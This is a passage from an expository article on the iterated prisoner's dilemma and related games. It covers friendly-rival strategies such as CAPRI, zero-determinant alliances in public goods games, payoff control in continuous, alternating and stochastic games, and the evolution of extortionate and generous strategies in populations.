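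Such a guarantee does not always prevent exploitation. Ueda suggests that extended tit-for-tat may do well when players make errors, but Y can exploit it by repeating the outcomes DC, CD, CD. Once each player has exploited the other, X cooperates and Y defects again. X then defects while Y cooperates, and the cycle repeats. Y averages 10/3 and X averages 5/3, so the strategy is neither a rival nor even a mild partner.

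### Friendly rivals

Without errors or discounting, tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival. With errors, the two roles conflict because a partner has to forgive Y's accidental defection and a rival has to punish a deliberate one, but X cannot see which it was. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) looked for strategies that are both partners and rivals when errors are rare and future payoffs are not discounted.

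They required that two players using a strategy cooperate almost all the time as the error rate goes to zero, and that no opponent earn more than the strategy's user in the long run when there are no errors. Any strategy that meets both requirements is also a partner, because Y can average R only if a rival X does too.

No memory-one strategy can be a rival and still reliably sustain cooperation with itself when players make errors. To keep cooperating, X needs pCC = 1, and to be a rival X needs pDD = 0 and pCD + pDC ≤ 1. Suppose both players use a strategy that meets these conditions and one of them slips. The next round is then CC with probability pCD·pDC and DD with probability (1 − pCD)(1 − pDC). The second probability minus the first is 1 − pCD − pDC, which is never negative, so the players are at least as likely to settle into mutual defection as into mutual cooperation. Only another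 slip gets them out of either. Tit-for-tat players don't settle into either, but alternate between CD and DC until another slip.

Murase and Baek checked the strategies that remember two or three rounds and never randomize. Eight of the 65,536 two-round strategies are friendly rivals, as are about 7 trillion of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ three-round strategies, or one in 2.6 million.

The best-known example with two rounds of memory combines tit-for-tat with its opposite. X normally plays tit-for-tat. After defecting by mistake, X does the reverse of Y's last move until the players cooperate again or Y defects twice in a row. If Y plays the same way, the outcomes after X's mistake are DC, DD, CD and then CC, so X lets Y exploit it once before cooperation resumes.

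With three rounds of memory, the players can skip the mutual defection, so X's mistake leads to DC, CD, CC. This is the shortest possible path, because Y must defect at least once in return to remain a rival. The pair loses 2 points from the mistake, compared with 6 on the longer path, 5 for win-stay lose-shift and 3 for generous tit-for-tat with f = 1/3.

Murase and Baek describe one strategy of this kind in five rules, whose initials give it the name CAPRI:

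- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept one punishment after defecting by mistake.
- Punish the other player's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once.
- Recover cooperation when either player cooperates during mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

Two rounds of memory are too few for these rules. X would have to cooperate both after CD followed by DC, when it has just punished Y, and after DC followed by CD, when it has just accepted punishment. Y could then use the cycle that defeats extended tit-for-tat, exploiting X twice for every time X exploits Y. With a third round of memory, X can tell whether the exchange began from mutual cooperation. If it did not, the fifth rule applies and X defects.

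That rule makes CAPRI closer to Grim than to tit-for-tat. Murase and Baek simulated it against random opponents with three rounds of memory, using the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The CAPRI player earned more than most of these opponents, while a player using the two-round strategy mostly earned the same as the opponent.

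## Does payoff control survive with more players and in other games?

Akin's lemma holds in groups of any size, but a single player's influence shrinks as the group grows. In a large group, no player alone can fix what the others earn or make cooperation worthwhile for them, though several players acting together can. Players can also control payoffs when they have many moves to choose from, take turns or face a changing environment, but tit-for-tat does not always keep its properties in these games.

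### Social dilemmas in groups

In the public goods game, each of n players either contributes 1 point or keeps it. The contributions grow by a factor r, which lies between 1 and n, and all players share the result equally, including those who gave nothing. Each contributor gets back r/n of their own point, so a player always earns more by defecting. But everyone earns r − 1 if all contribute and 0 if nobody does.

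Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, study a wider class of games. A player's payoff depends on their own move and on how many of the others cooperate. The game is a social dilemma if three conditions hold:

- No player is worse off when more of the others cooperate.
- In a mixed group, defectors earn more than cooperators.
- Everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.

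The volunteer's dilemma also belongs to this class. The whole group gets a benefit if at least one player volunteers and bears a cost, and further volunteers do not increase the benefit.

### A line in a group of four

A memory-one player X in a group can react to their own last move and to the number of others who cooperated. Let pC,j be X's probability of cooperating after X and j others cooperated, and pD,j the probability after X defected and j others cooperated. With vC,j and vD,j as the matching outcome shares, Akin's lemma without discounting becomes

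Σ (1 − pC,j)·vC,j = Σ pD,j·vD,j,

where both sums run over j from 0 to n − 1. The left side again counts X's switches to defection and the right side X's switches to cooperation. The others can use any strategies, and can even coordinate them, without upsetting this balance.

A zero-determinant (ZD) player in a group controls the relation between πX and πO, the mean of the other players' average payoffs:

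πO − κ = χ(πX − κ).

For n = 4 and r = 2, the table gives X's payoff in a round, followed by the mean payoff of the other three players.

| Others who cooperate | X cooperates | X defects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.83 | 1, 0.33 |
| 1 | 0, 0.67 | 0.5, 0.17 |
| 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If we plot these pairs, the four points where X cooperates lie on a segment of slope 1/3 from (−0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). The four where X defects lie on a parallel segment from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.5). As in the two-player game, a ZD player switches moves with a probability proportional to the vertical distance between the last round's point and the chosen line. The line must therefore run between the two segments, though it may touch them.

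The following examples use φ = 1 as the constant of proportionality. Their probabilities are for rounds after 3, 2, 1 and 0 of the others cooperated, in that order.

| Class | After X cooperated | After X defected | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | πO = πX |
| Generous | 1, 11/12, 5/6, 3/4 | 3/4, 2/3, 7/12, 1/2 | πO − 1 = (πX − 1)/2 |
| Extortionate | 1/2, 5/12, 1/3, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/6, 1/12, 0 | πO = πX/2 |
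| Equalizer | 1/2, 2/3, 5/6, 1 | 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | πO = 1/2 |

The fair strategy is proportional tit-for-tat, under which X cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of others who cooperated in the last round. Fair strategies exist in every social dilemma of this class, whatever the group size, but they equalize payoffs less than tit-for-tat does between two players. If two of the others always cooperate and the third always defects, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds and averages 0.67, equal to the mean of the other three. The defector, however, averages 1.33 and the two cooperators only 0.33 each, so X's fairness does not stop others from taking advantage of the group.

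Hilbe and colleagues also show that, in a game of M rounds, the expected payoffs deviate from the line by at most 1/(φM). For proportional tit-for-tat in the public goods game, the gap between X's expected total and the other players' mean total therefore never exceeds one contribution.

When the game may end after any round, a player cannot enforce the fair line, just as in the two-player case. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* treats such games in general. In the four-player example, a short calculation shows that enforcing an extortionate or generous line of slope χ requires a continuation probability δ of at least (3χ − 1)/(1 + χ), which is 1/3 at slope 1/2 and about 0.89 at slope 0.9.

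### What one player cannot do and an alliance can

A line through (0, 0) stays above X's defecting points only if its slope is at least 1/3, so X's gain can be at most three times the mean gain of the others. At that limit X never returns to cooperation after defecting, and in the long run simply always defects. A single extortioner in this game therefore never gets a better ratio than a plain defector. In general, the highest ratio is

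(n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n),

which falls towards r/(r − 1) as the group grows. Equalizers disappear altogether when n is above 2r/(r − 1). *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* points out that a higher multiplication factor weakens a ZD player too. With four players, raising r from 2 to 3 lowers the highest ratio from 3 to 1.8. The others profit more from one another's contributions and so depend less on X. As in the two-player game, X cannot fix X's own payoff.

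Hilbe and colleagues then let k players form an alliance in which each uses the same ZD strategy. Each ally's "others" are the k − 1 remaining allies and the n − k outsiders. If πA is the allies' mean payoff and πO now stands for the outsiders' mean payoff, adding up the allies' individual equations gives

(k − 1)πA + (n − k)πO = (n − 1)[χπA + (1 − χ)κ].

This is again a line with baseline κ, but its slope is

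(χ(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k),

which is smaller than χ whenever k is above 1 and χ is below 1. Two mildly extortionate allies are thus more extortionate together than either is alone. Allies who use different ZD strategies cannot enforce any relation that a uniform alliance could not.

The table shows what this means for the public goods game with r = 2.

| Players | Highest extortion ratio for one player | Values at which one player can fix the others' mean | Allies needed to fix the outsiders' mean at some value | Allies needed to fix it at any value from 0 to 1 |
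|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/2 only | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.25 | None | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.02 | None | 34 | 50 |

In a group of ten, four allies can fix the outsiders' mean payoff anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A fifth ally extends the range to all payoffs between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and removes any limit on extortion. In general, an alliance gains this much control once it makes up a fraction (r − 1)/r of the group, because the outsiders can then gain nothing by cooperating among themselves. If all the outsiders contribute and the k allies don't, each outsider gets back r(n − k)/n points for the 1 point contributed, which is no more than 1 once the alliance reaches that size.

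Other dilemmas allow less control over payoffs. In a volunteer's dilemma with benefit 1.5 and cost 1, any player can secure 0.5 by volunteering in every round, and nobody can earn more than 1.5. So even an alliance of all the other players cannot push the extortion ratio above 3. The alliance can fix the remaining player's payoff only at 0.5.

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances of different sizes in groups of seven, with r = 3 and outsiders who used random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over the outsiders, and fair alliances reduced inequality the most. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the highest payoffs by being generous. An ally who withholds a contribution to punish an outsider also punishes every other ally, and generous players withhold less often.

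### Partner strategies in groups

Between two players, X alone can make full cooperation the best reply. In a larger group this is often impossible, whatever strategy X uses. Contributing lowers another player Y's payoff by 1 − r/n, after counting Y's own share of the return, and the most X can offer in exchange is a contribution worth r/n to Y. If n is above 2r, this is too little to compensate Y, so other players must also respond to Y. More than n/r − 1 players must do so in total, which means at least five in a group of ten when r = 2.

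Even this many are enough only if they all stop contributing as soon as Y does. Proportional tit-for-tat is much gentler. If k players use it and there is no discounting, each of them ends up cooperating at the average rate of the n − k outsiders. Total contributions are then n/(n − k) times what the outsiders give, so each outsider's share is r/(n − k) times the outsiders' total. The outsiders therefore earn what they would in a public goods game without the k players. If the other outsiders ignore Y's behaviour, contributing raises Y's payoff only when n − k is below r. With r = 2 in a group of ten, all nine other players must use proportional tit-for-tat.

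The next table shows when two nice strategies support cooperation if everyone except Y uses them. One is proportional tit-for-tat, and the other is a group version of Grim, in which players cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. Each entry is the lowest δ at which Y cannot gain by defecting when r = 2.

| Players | Grim | Proportional tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
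| 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The threshold for Grim is (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), which never rises above 1/r, so patient players can still cooperate in large groups. But under Grim, one defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for everybody. Proportional tit-for-tat players respond to a single defector by defecting with probability only 1/(n − 1), so Y loses the gains from cooperation more slowly and must be more patient for cooperation to last.

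Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a related property, robustness. In a population of N players who meet in groups of n, a cooperative strategy is robust if no rare newcomer with another strategy can earn more than the players who already use it. Checking a strategy only requires computing how it fares against four extreme opponents, each of whom maximizes or minimizes either the sum or the difference of the players' scores.

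When the population size N is much larger than the group size n, most groups contain no newcomer, so the residents earn about as much as under full cooperation. To be robust, the residents need only keep the newcomer from earning more than that, which is the mild partner condition. If the whole population plays in one group, every resident meets the newcomer. Residents must then keep up with the newcomer's payoff, as rivals do, and the only robust cooperators resemble tit-for-tat.

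Stewart and Plotkin measured how common robust strategies are by drawing a million cooperative and a million defecting strategies at random and testing each against 100,000 random newcomers. As groups grew, robust cooperators became rarer relative to robust defectors. Longer memory made robust cooperators relatively more common, because players can punish rare defections more effectively. In their proof, a player who remembers m rounds of an n-player game behaves like a memory-one player in a game with n × m players, where the extra "shadow" players repeat the moves of earlier rounds.

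Errors make it harder to sustain cooperation in groups. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* takes up this problem and extends to groups the friendly rivals of the previous section, who cooperate with each other but never let an opponent get ahead.

### Many moves and continuous choices

For games with more than two moves, Ueda states the lemma separately for each of X's moves, because X must start and stop playing each one equally often. A player with three moves therefore imposes two independent equations on the outcome shares, compared with one for a player with two moves.

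*Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* extends payoff control to games in which players choose from a continuum, such as how much to invest in each other. Suppose that a player who gives an amount y between 0 and 1 pays c(y) and provides the other with b(y), where both functions start at 0 and increase. X can enforce a line while giving only 0 or 1. After Y gives y, X gives 1 with probability

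[c(y) + χ·b(y) + κ(1 − χ)] / [b(1) + χ·c(1)].

Substituting this into the two payoffs gives πY − κ = χ(πX − κ) in the long run, whatever amounts Y chooses. For slopes χ from 0 up to 1, the formula gives a valid probability at every baseline κ from 0 to b(1) − c(1), the payoff from full cooperation, which is the same range as in the two-move game.

For example, let c(y) = y and b(y) = 3√y, and suppose X chooses χ = 1. If Y always gives 1/4, X gives 1 in about 44% of rounds and 0 in the rest, and both players average 1.06. If Y gave 1 in every round, both would average 2. X can therefore keep the average payoffs equal using only two moves, even though Y has infinitely many.

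### Taking turns

In many interactions, players do not move simultaneously. McAvoy and Hauert (2016), in *Autocratic strategies for alternating games*, extend ZD strategies to games in which players take turns, either strictly or at random. These games are asymmetric because it matters who moves first and who moves more often.

Moving second can be an advantage. Suppose that two players take turns in the donation game, with cost c and benefit b, and that another move follows with probability δ. Y moves first, and X copies each of Y's moves. If V is the discounted number of times that Y cooperates, X's cooperation has discounted weight δV, so

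X's total − Y's total = (1 − δ)(b + c)V,

which is never negative. X never defects first, and when δb is above c, Y does best by always cooperating. So X can support full cooperation without ever falling behind, even though the game may end. No strategy can do this when the players move simultaneously, but here X's opening move is already a reply.

If a random draw decides who moves, the player who moves more often has more chances to give. Suppose X makes two thirds of the moves. Each of Y's moves is followed by two of X's on average, so a fair X should return cooperation only half the time. If Y makes two thirds of the moves instead, X cannot return everything that a fully cooperative Y gives, even by always cooperating. X then earns more than Y, so no strategy for X can guarantee equal payoffs.

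### Games whose state changes

In a stochastic game, the players' moves also affect which game they play next. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends ZD strategies to this setting. According to Ueda, McAvoy and colleagues also developed a learning algorithm for finding such strategies.

Copying the last move is no longer enough to equalize payoffs. Suppose that cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 3 when a shared resource is rich, but only 1.5 when it is poor. The resource is rich after mutual cooperation and poor after any defection. X plays tit-for-tat, and Y repeats a cycle of three rounds:

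| Round | Resource | X | Y | X's payoff | Y's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rich | C | D | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | Poor | D | C | 1.5 | −1 |
| 3 | Poor | C | C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Y averages 0.83 and X averages 0.33. Each exploits the other once per cycle, but Y does so when cooperation is worth the most, and X retaliates when it is worth less.

X can prevent this by defecting whenever Y's total is higher and cooperating otherwise. Y's lead then cannot grow while Y is ahead, and X's lead cannot grow while Y is level or behind. The difference between the totals therefore never exceeds 4 points, the largest gap possible in one round, and the long-run averages are equal if they exist. Y then does best by cooperating in every round, which keeps the resource rich and raises both payoffs. X must track the running difference in scores, which depends on the whole history, whereas two players in an unchanging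 prisoner's dilemma need to remember only the last move.

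## Which of these strategies spread in evolving populations?

A player who never earns less than the opponent in any match can still earn less than everyone else in the population. Payoff control concerns a single match, but a strategy spreads when its users do well on average over all their matches, including those against each other. Extortionate players win their matches but earn little from one another, so they succeed only in very small populations. In larger ones, generous partner strategies usually do better.

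### Imitation and mutation

Most studies model a population of N players who each use one strategy and play the repeated game with all the others. From time to time, a random player compares payoffs with another player, the role model, and copies the role model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−w(πmodel − πown)]),

where w is the strength of selection. If w is zero, players ignore payoffs and copy at random. If w is large, they almost never copy someone who earns less. Occasionally a player instead tries a strategy drawn at random, which researchers call a mutation.

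To see how this differs from winning a match, suppose that some players use the generous zero-determinant (ZD) strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) and the rest use Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). With the standard payoffs and no discounting, they earn:

| | Against a generous player | Against an extortionate player |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous player** | 3 | 1.4 |
| **Extortionate player** | 2.2 | 1 |

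An extortionate player outscores a generous one whenever they meet. But in a population of N players, a lone extortioner averages 2.2, while the generous players average 3 − 1.6/(N − 1), which is more if N is above 3. A lone generous player averages 1.4, while the extortioners average 1 + 1.2/(N − 1), which is less if N is above 4. In populations of five or more, generous players therefore earn more in any mix of the two types.

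If mutations are rare, each new strategy either dies out or takes over the population before the next one appears. A mutant strategy takes over with probability

ρ = 1/(1 + Σ exp[−w(D(1) + … + D(k))]),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1 and D(j) is the mutants' average payoff minus the other players' when there are j mutants. If payoffs make no difference, ρ is 1/N. In a population of ten with w = 1, a single generous player takes over from extortioners about 30% of the time, and a single extortioner takes over from generous players about 0.5% of the time. The neutral chance is 10%.

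### Evolutionary stability and robustness

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any rare mutant does worse. If a mutant earns as much against the existing players (the residents) as they earn against each other, it must earn less than residents do in matches against mutants. Hardly any strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes this test. In a population of tit-for-tat players, for example, someone who always cooperates behaves and earns exactly like everyone else. The number of such players can grow by chance, a process called neutral drift.

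In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) use a weaker requirement called robustness. A resident strategy is robust if no mutant strategy has more than the neutral chance, 1/N, of taking over.

Write πmr for a mutant's payoff against a resident, πrm for the resident's payoff in the same match, and πmm and πrr for matches between two players of the same type. If selection is weak, so that payoffs have only a small effect on copying, the resident strategy is robust when every mutant satisfies

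(N − 2)πmm + (2N − 1)πmr ≤ (N + 1)πrm + 2(N − 2)πrr.

In a large population, this compares πmm + 2πmr with πrm + 2πrr, as if mutants made up a third of the population throughout.

If the residents use a nice strategy, πrr is R. No mutants can earn more than R from each other, so the worst case is πmm = R. The condition then becomes

R − πmr ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1) · (R − πrm).

For a nice strategy to be robust, a mutant who lowers a resident's payoff must lose at least a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction is 1 when N = 2, about 0.58 when N = 10 and 0.51 when N = 100, and it approaches 1/2 as N grows. On the payoff map, a nice strategy is robust if its enforced region lies on or below the line through (R, R) with this fraction as its slope. The corresponding line is horizontal for a mild partner strategy and has slope 1 for a rival strategy. Robust cooperators therefore have to be almost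 rivals in a very small population, but the required slope is only about half as steep in a large one.

A generous ZD strategy enforces a line of slope χ through (R, R), so in a population of N players it is robust when χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1). Stewart and Plotkin prove that no other ZD strategies are robust when selection is weak. If N is greater than 2, a suitable generous ZD strategy can replace any ZD strategy with a baseline below R.

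Under weak selection, a partner strategy can still be replaced. Win-stay lose-shift is a partner strategy in the donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost c = 1. A co-player who always defects against it averages 1.5 instead of 2, a loss of 0.5, while the win-stay lose-shift player averages −0.5, a loss of 2.5. A mutant who always defected against residents but cooperated with other mutants could therefore spread. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that replaces win-stay lose-shift.

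They also simulated 1,000 populations of 100 ZD players, all of whom began with extortionate strategies. The average baseline rose from the mutual-defection payoff towards the mutual-cooperation payoff. When players could use any memory-one strategy, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance, and less time than expected by chance near extortionate strategies.

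A longer memory does not help mutants invade a robust generous strategy. Press and Dyson's theorem implies that memory cannot extend the range of πmr and πrm, the payoffs to a mutant and a resident when they play each other. The theorem does not cover πmm, the payoff to a mutant playing another mutant. Mutants with long memories may do better against each other, but they still cannot average more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

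### Competition among ZD strategies

Akin asked which ZD strategy wins when several compete in an infinite population. In his model, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how much its users' average payoff exceeds the population's. He left out tit-for-tat and its mixtures with Repeat, which have no single baseline.

Two players with the same ZD strategy each earn its baseline κ, unless the strategy locks them into a single unequal outcome, CD or DC, in which case their payoffs depend on the opening moves. If all the strategies have positive slopes, the one with the highest baseline takes over. When players with different baselines meet, both earn something between the two baselines, and the player with the lower baseline earns more. The strategy with the higher baseline therefore does better against both types of opponent. In the example above, it earns 3 rather than 2.2 against a high-baseline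 player, and 1.4 rather than 1 against a low-baseline player.

If all the slopes are negative, the strategy with the lowest baseline spreads. For example, two strategies might both have slope −1/2, with baselines 2 and 3. When their users meet, the lines cross where the low-baseline player earns 4 and the other earns 1. The choice between the two strategies is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The low-baseline strategy spreads until everyone earns 2, instead of the 3 they would earn if everyone used the other strategy.

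When the slopes have opposite signs, the two strategies coexist if the one with the higher baseline has the negative slope. If that strategy has the positive slope instead, whichever strategy is common enough at the start takes over.

Akin also considered players whose success depends on their lead over their opponents instead of their own payoff. In that case, the strategy with the lowest baseline always wins. This explains why extortion does well in very small populations. In a population of two, each player competes for imitation only with their opponent, so only their lead matters.

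### Extortion as a stepping stone

Always defect is hard to displace directly. With the standard payoffs, an always-cooperating mutant in a population of defectors earns 0, while the defectors earn at least 1. An extortionate player who opens with defection earns exactly 1 against defectors and other extortioners, the same as defectors earn against each other, so extortioners can become common by neutral drift.

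Once extortioners are common, a mutant that cooperates with them can earn more than they do. Suppose an extortioner's gain above P is three times its opponent's. In a population of N players, a mutant who gains g against each extortioner averages P + g, while the extortioners average P + 3g/(N − 1), because each of them meets only one mutant. The mutant therefore earns more if N is above 4. For an extortion ratio of 1/χ, N must be above 1 + 1/χ. An always-cooperating mutant averages about 1.91 among extortioners with a ratio of 3, whereas it would earn 0 against a defector.

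Akin proves the corresponding result for infinite populations. If 2P < T + S and no other strategy in the population has pDD = 0, an extortionate strategy is unstable against all of them. Always defect is stable under the same condition on pDD. Extortion can therefore help a population move from defection to cooperation even though extortioners do not stay common.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also finds that coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones. One exception is that ZD players who can recognize each other can be evolutionarily stable while exploiting everyone else. Recognition removes extortioners' main weakness, the low payoff they get from one another.

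### All the robust memory-one strategies

When selection is strong, even small payoff differences matter, and in a large population a strategy is robust exactly when no mutant can earn more against residents than residents earn against each other. This is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, found all the memory-one strategies that meet it, for any repeated game with two players and two moves. Apart from the equalizers, there are three types:

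- Self-cooperators keep cooperating with each other (pCC = 1). The robust ones are the partner strategies, apart from boundary cases.
- Self-defectors keep defecting against each other (pDD = 0). With the standard payoffs, they are robust if 2pDC < 1 − pCC and 4pDC < 1 − pCD.
- Self-alternators take turns exploiting each other (pCD = 0 and pDC = 1). With the standard payoffs, they are robust if pCC < 4/5 and pDD < 3/5.

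The conditions for self-defectors come from the same substitution as the partner conditions. With pDD = 0, Akin's lemma gives

pDC(πY − 1) = (2pDC − 1 + pCC)·vCC + (4pDC − 1 + pCD)·vCD.

If both brackets are negative, Y cannot earn more than 1, and whatever Y gains from X's cooperation in one round, it loses more in others. Always defect meets both conditions because all of its probabilities are zero. The extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) meets neither.

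Populations soon drift away from equalizers. In simulations, they spent less than 0.01% of the time near equalizers and more than 97% near the three types above.

Under weak selection, self-defectors are never robust, because a mutant can treat residents as they treat each other but cooperate with other mutants. Such a mutant earns more in matches between mutants and loses nothing in matches with residents.

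How often a population cooperates depends largely on how many robust strategies of each type there are, because random mutations produce strategies from the larger set more often. The next table uses Stewart and Plotkin's conditions to show what fraction of the strategies with pCC = 1, and of those with pDD = 0, are robust in the donation game.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | Robust share of self-cooperators | Robust share of self-defectors |
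|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 30% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 37% |
| 1.05 | 2% | 47% |

### When the payoffs evolve too

Stewart and Plotkin also let players' payoffs mutate. In their main simulation, the benefit b and cost c of cooperation rise together along the line b = 1.25c + 1.75, starting from b = 3 and c = 1. Most of the 100 players cooperate at first, so a mutant with a higher b and c earns more because the reward b − c is larger. When b is 8 and c is 5, the reward has risen from 2 to 3, but the ratio b/c has fallen from 3 to 1.6, so fewer cooperative strategies and more defecting strategies are robust. Defection takes over, and the average payoff often falls even though mutual cooperation would give a higher payoff than before.

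The collapse also occurs when selection is weak, when new strategies differ only slightly from old ones, and when payoffs mutate a thousand times less often than strategies. But it depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Cooperation survives if the benefit b can grow while the cost c stays fixed. If costs rise faster than benefits, selection reduces both and cooperation spreads.

In another version, an exploited cooperator can recover a share α of the benefit. After cooperation collapses, α rises until αb is greater than c. Cooperating with a defector is then better than defecting, so the game becomes a snowdrift game, in which each of two stuck drivers would rather shovel alone than stay stuck but would prefer that the other do it. Players who alternate between cooperation and defection then become the most common type.

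### Partners and rivals in simulated populations

In 2018, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak tested when evolving populations end up near partner strategies, which support full cooperation, or rival strategies, which never earn less than the opponent. They mainly studied reactive strategies in the donation game, without discounting. Each simulation began with a population that always defected and introduced ten million random mutant strategies one after another. Each mutant strategy either took over, with the probability ρ given earlier, or died out. The researchers measured how much of the time the population's strategy was within 0.1 of a partner or a rival strategy.

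In this game, a reactive player is a partner if they always cooperate after cooperation and forgive less than a fraction 1 − c/b of defections, and a rival if they never forgive. With b/c = 3, about 7% of all reactive strategies are within 0.1 of a partner and 10% are within 0.1 of a rival. Populations spent far more time near these two sets than their size would suggest.

Starting from b/c = 3, a population of 50 and no errors, they varied one factor at a time:

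- **Benefit.** They raised b/c from 1 to 4. Higher benefits favoured partners, for two reasons. There are more partner strategies, since players can forgive up to a third of defections at b/c = 1.5 and up to three quarters at b/c = 4, and more starting strategies lead to them.
- **Population size.** They used populations of 2 to 64 players. Small populations favoured rivals, even though the set of partner strategies was the same. In a small population, lowering the others' payoffs is almost as useful as raising one's own.
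- **Errors.** They raised the error rate from 0.01% to 10%. Partners did best when errors were rare.

The same patterns appeared for memory-one strategies in games that may end. Short games also favoured rivals, because no partner strategy exists if the probability of another round, δ, is below c/b. At b/c = 3, that means an expected length of less than 1.5 rounds.

None of these populations settles permanently. Tit-for-tat players can replace defectors, more forgiving players can replace tit-for-tat players, and players who always cooperate can then become common by drift. At that point defectors can invade again. The average level of cooperation depends on how long each phase lasts.

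### Larger populations and more mutation

A population of 1,000 with frequent mutations can cooperate even when the benefit is barely larger than the cost. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated such populations in 289 games of four types, setting R = 1 and P = 0 and varying T and S. Each generation, every player picks one random opponent, so players take part in two matches on average. Then 1% of the players switch to a random strategy, and the others compare payoffs with a random role model, as described earlier.

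| Game | Better move in a single round | Memory-one players | Memory-two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | Maximum payoff | Maximum payoff |
| Stag hunt | Match the other player | Maximum payoff | Maximum payoff |
| Harmony | Always cooperate | Maximum payoff | Maximum payoff |
| Snowdrift | Do the opposite | Often less | Maximum payoff |

The maximum is the highest average payoff that two players can share. They reach it by always cooperating if T + S is below 2R and by taking turns defecting if T + S is above 2R. With only 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.01%, payoffs stayed low in many of the prisoner's dilemmas.

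Nowak explains the difference by measuring how long populations spend in cooperative and defecting states. A defecting population keeps defecting until mutations produce enough players with strategies like tit-for-tat, who then do well by cooperating with each other. A higher mutation rate shortens this defecting period in populations of any size.

The effect of mutation on cooperation depends on population size. Cooperation usually ends when players drift towards forgiving too much, which lets defectors invade. In a population of 100, more mutation makes this happen sooner. In populations of 500 or 1,000, cooperative periods last as long or longer with more mutation. Nowak attributes this to diversity, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. With 1,000 players and 1% mutation, about ten players try a random strategy in each generation, and many of these strategies exploit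 players who always forgive.

Mutation can also be too frequent to sustain high cooperation. In donation games with a high cost, populations of 1,000 players under strong selection cooperated almost all the time at mutation rates between 0.5% and 5%. At higher rates, random strategies outweighed the effects of selection.

Earlier studies usually found less cooperation because of how they set up their simulations. Many assumed that mutations were so rare that only two strategies competed at once. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak reported in 2023 that mutation increases cooperation, but every player in their model met every other, which limited populations to 100 or 200 players. In Nowak's model, computing time grows only in proportion to the population. When cooperating cost about 95% of the benefit, players with two rounds of memory reached a median payoff of 54% of the maximum with 100 players,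 97% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000. In the earlier table, only 2% of cooperative strategies are robust at this ratio, so counting robust strategies is a poor guide to how much cooperation evolves when mutations are frequent and the population is large.

Nowak also changed the way new strategies arise. Earlier studies usually drew each probability evenly from the range 0 to 1. Nowak set each one to almost 0 a third of the time, to almost 1 a third of the time, and drew it evenly otherwise. Lasting cooperation requires a pCC very close to 1. His method produces a pCC within 0.0001 of its highest value about a third of the time, whereas an even draw does so about once in 10,000 draws. With even draws, the populations reached the maximum payoff in only a few games. The result therefore depends on players often trying extreme strategies. In his own literature review, Nowak mentions two studies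 in which mutants resembled existing strategies more closely and cooperation became less common.

### Why memory-one players get stuck in snowdrift games

In many snowdrift games, a pair does best when the players take turns cooperating while the other defects. Two memory-one strategies achieve this. With Swap, (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2), the players exchange roles every round. With Hold, (1/2, 1, 0, 1/2), they keep the same roles until an error, then randomize until one again cooperates while the other defects. Either way, both earn the same in the long run.

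Swap is always a Nash equilibrium in these games, but Hold is one only if T = S, when both roles have the same payoff. Suppose T = 3, S = 2, R = 1 and P = 0. Two Hold players average 2.5 each. A mutant who plays (0, 1, 0, 0), apart from rare errors, always defects when the roles are undecided, so it gets the better role against Hold and averages 3. The mutant strategy spreads, but two players who both use it take different roles only after an error, and the next error returns them to mutual defection. They spend about half of their time there and average only 1.25.

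Swap players cannot spread in this population, because a Swap player who meets a stubborn player cooperates in a third of the rounds and averages about 0.67, less than 1.25. Nowak calls this the Hold-trap. In his simulations it occurred when S was greater than R, and T differed from S.

Random starting populations tend to fall into the trap because Hold earns slightly more than Swap against random strategies, by about 0.04 × (T + S − 1) on average, or 0.16 in this example. Populations that began with Swap strategies reached the maximum payoff in every game. With two rounds of memory, many versions of both Hold and Swap are stable and efficient, and the simulations always reached one.

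### Memory and information in networks

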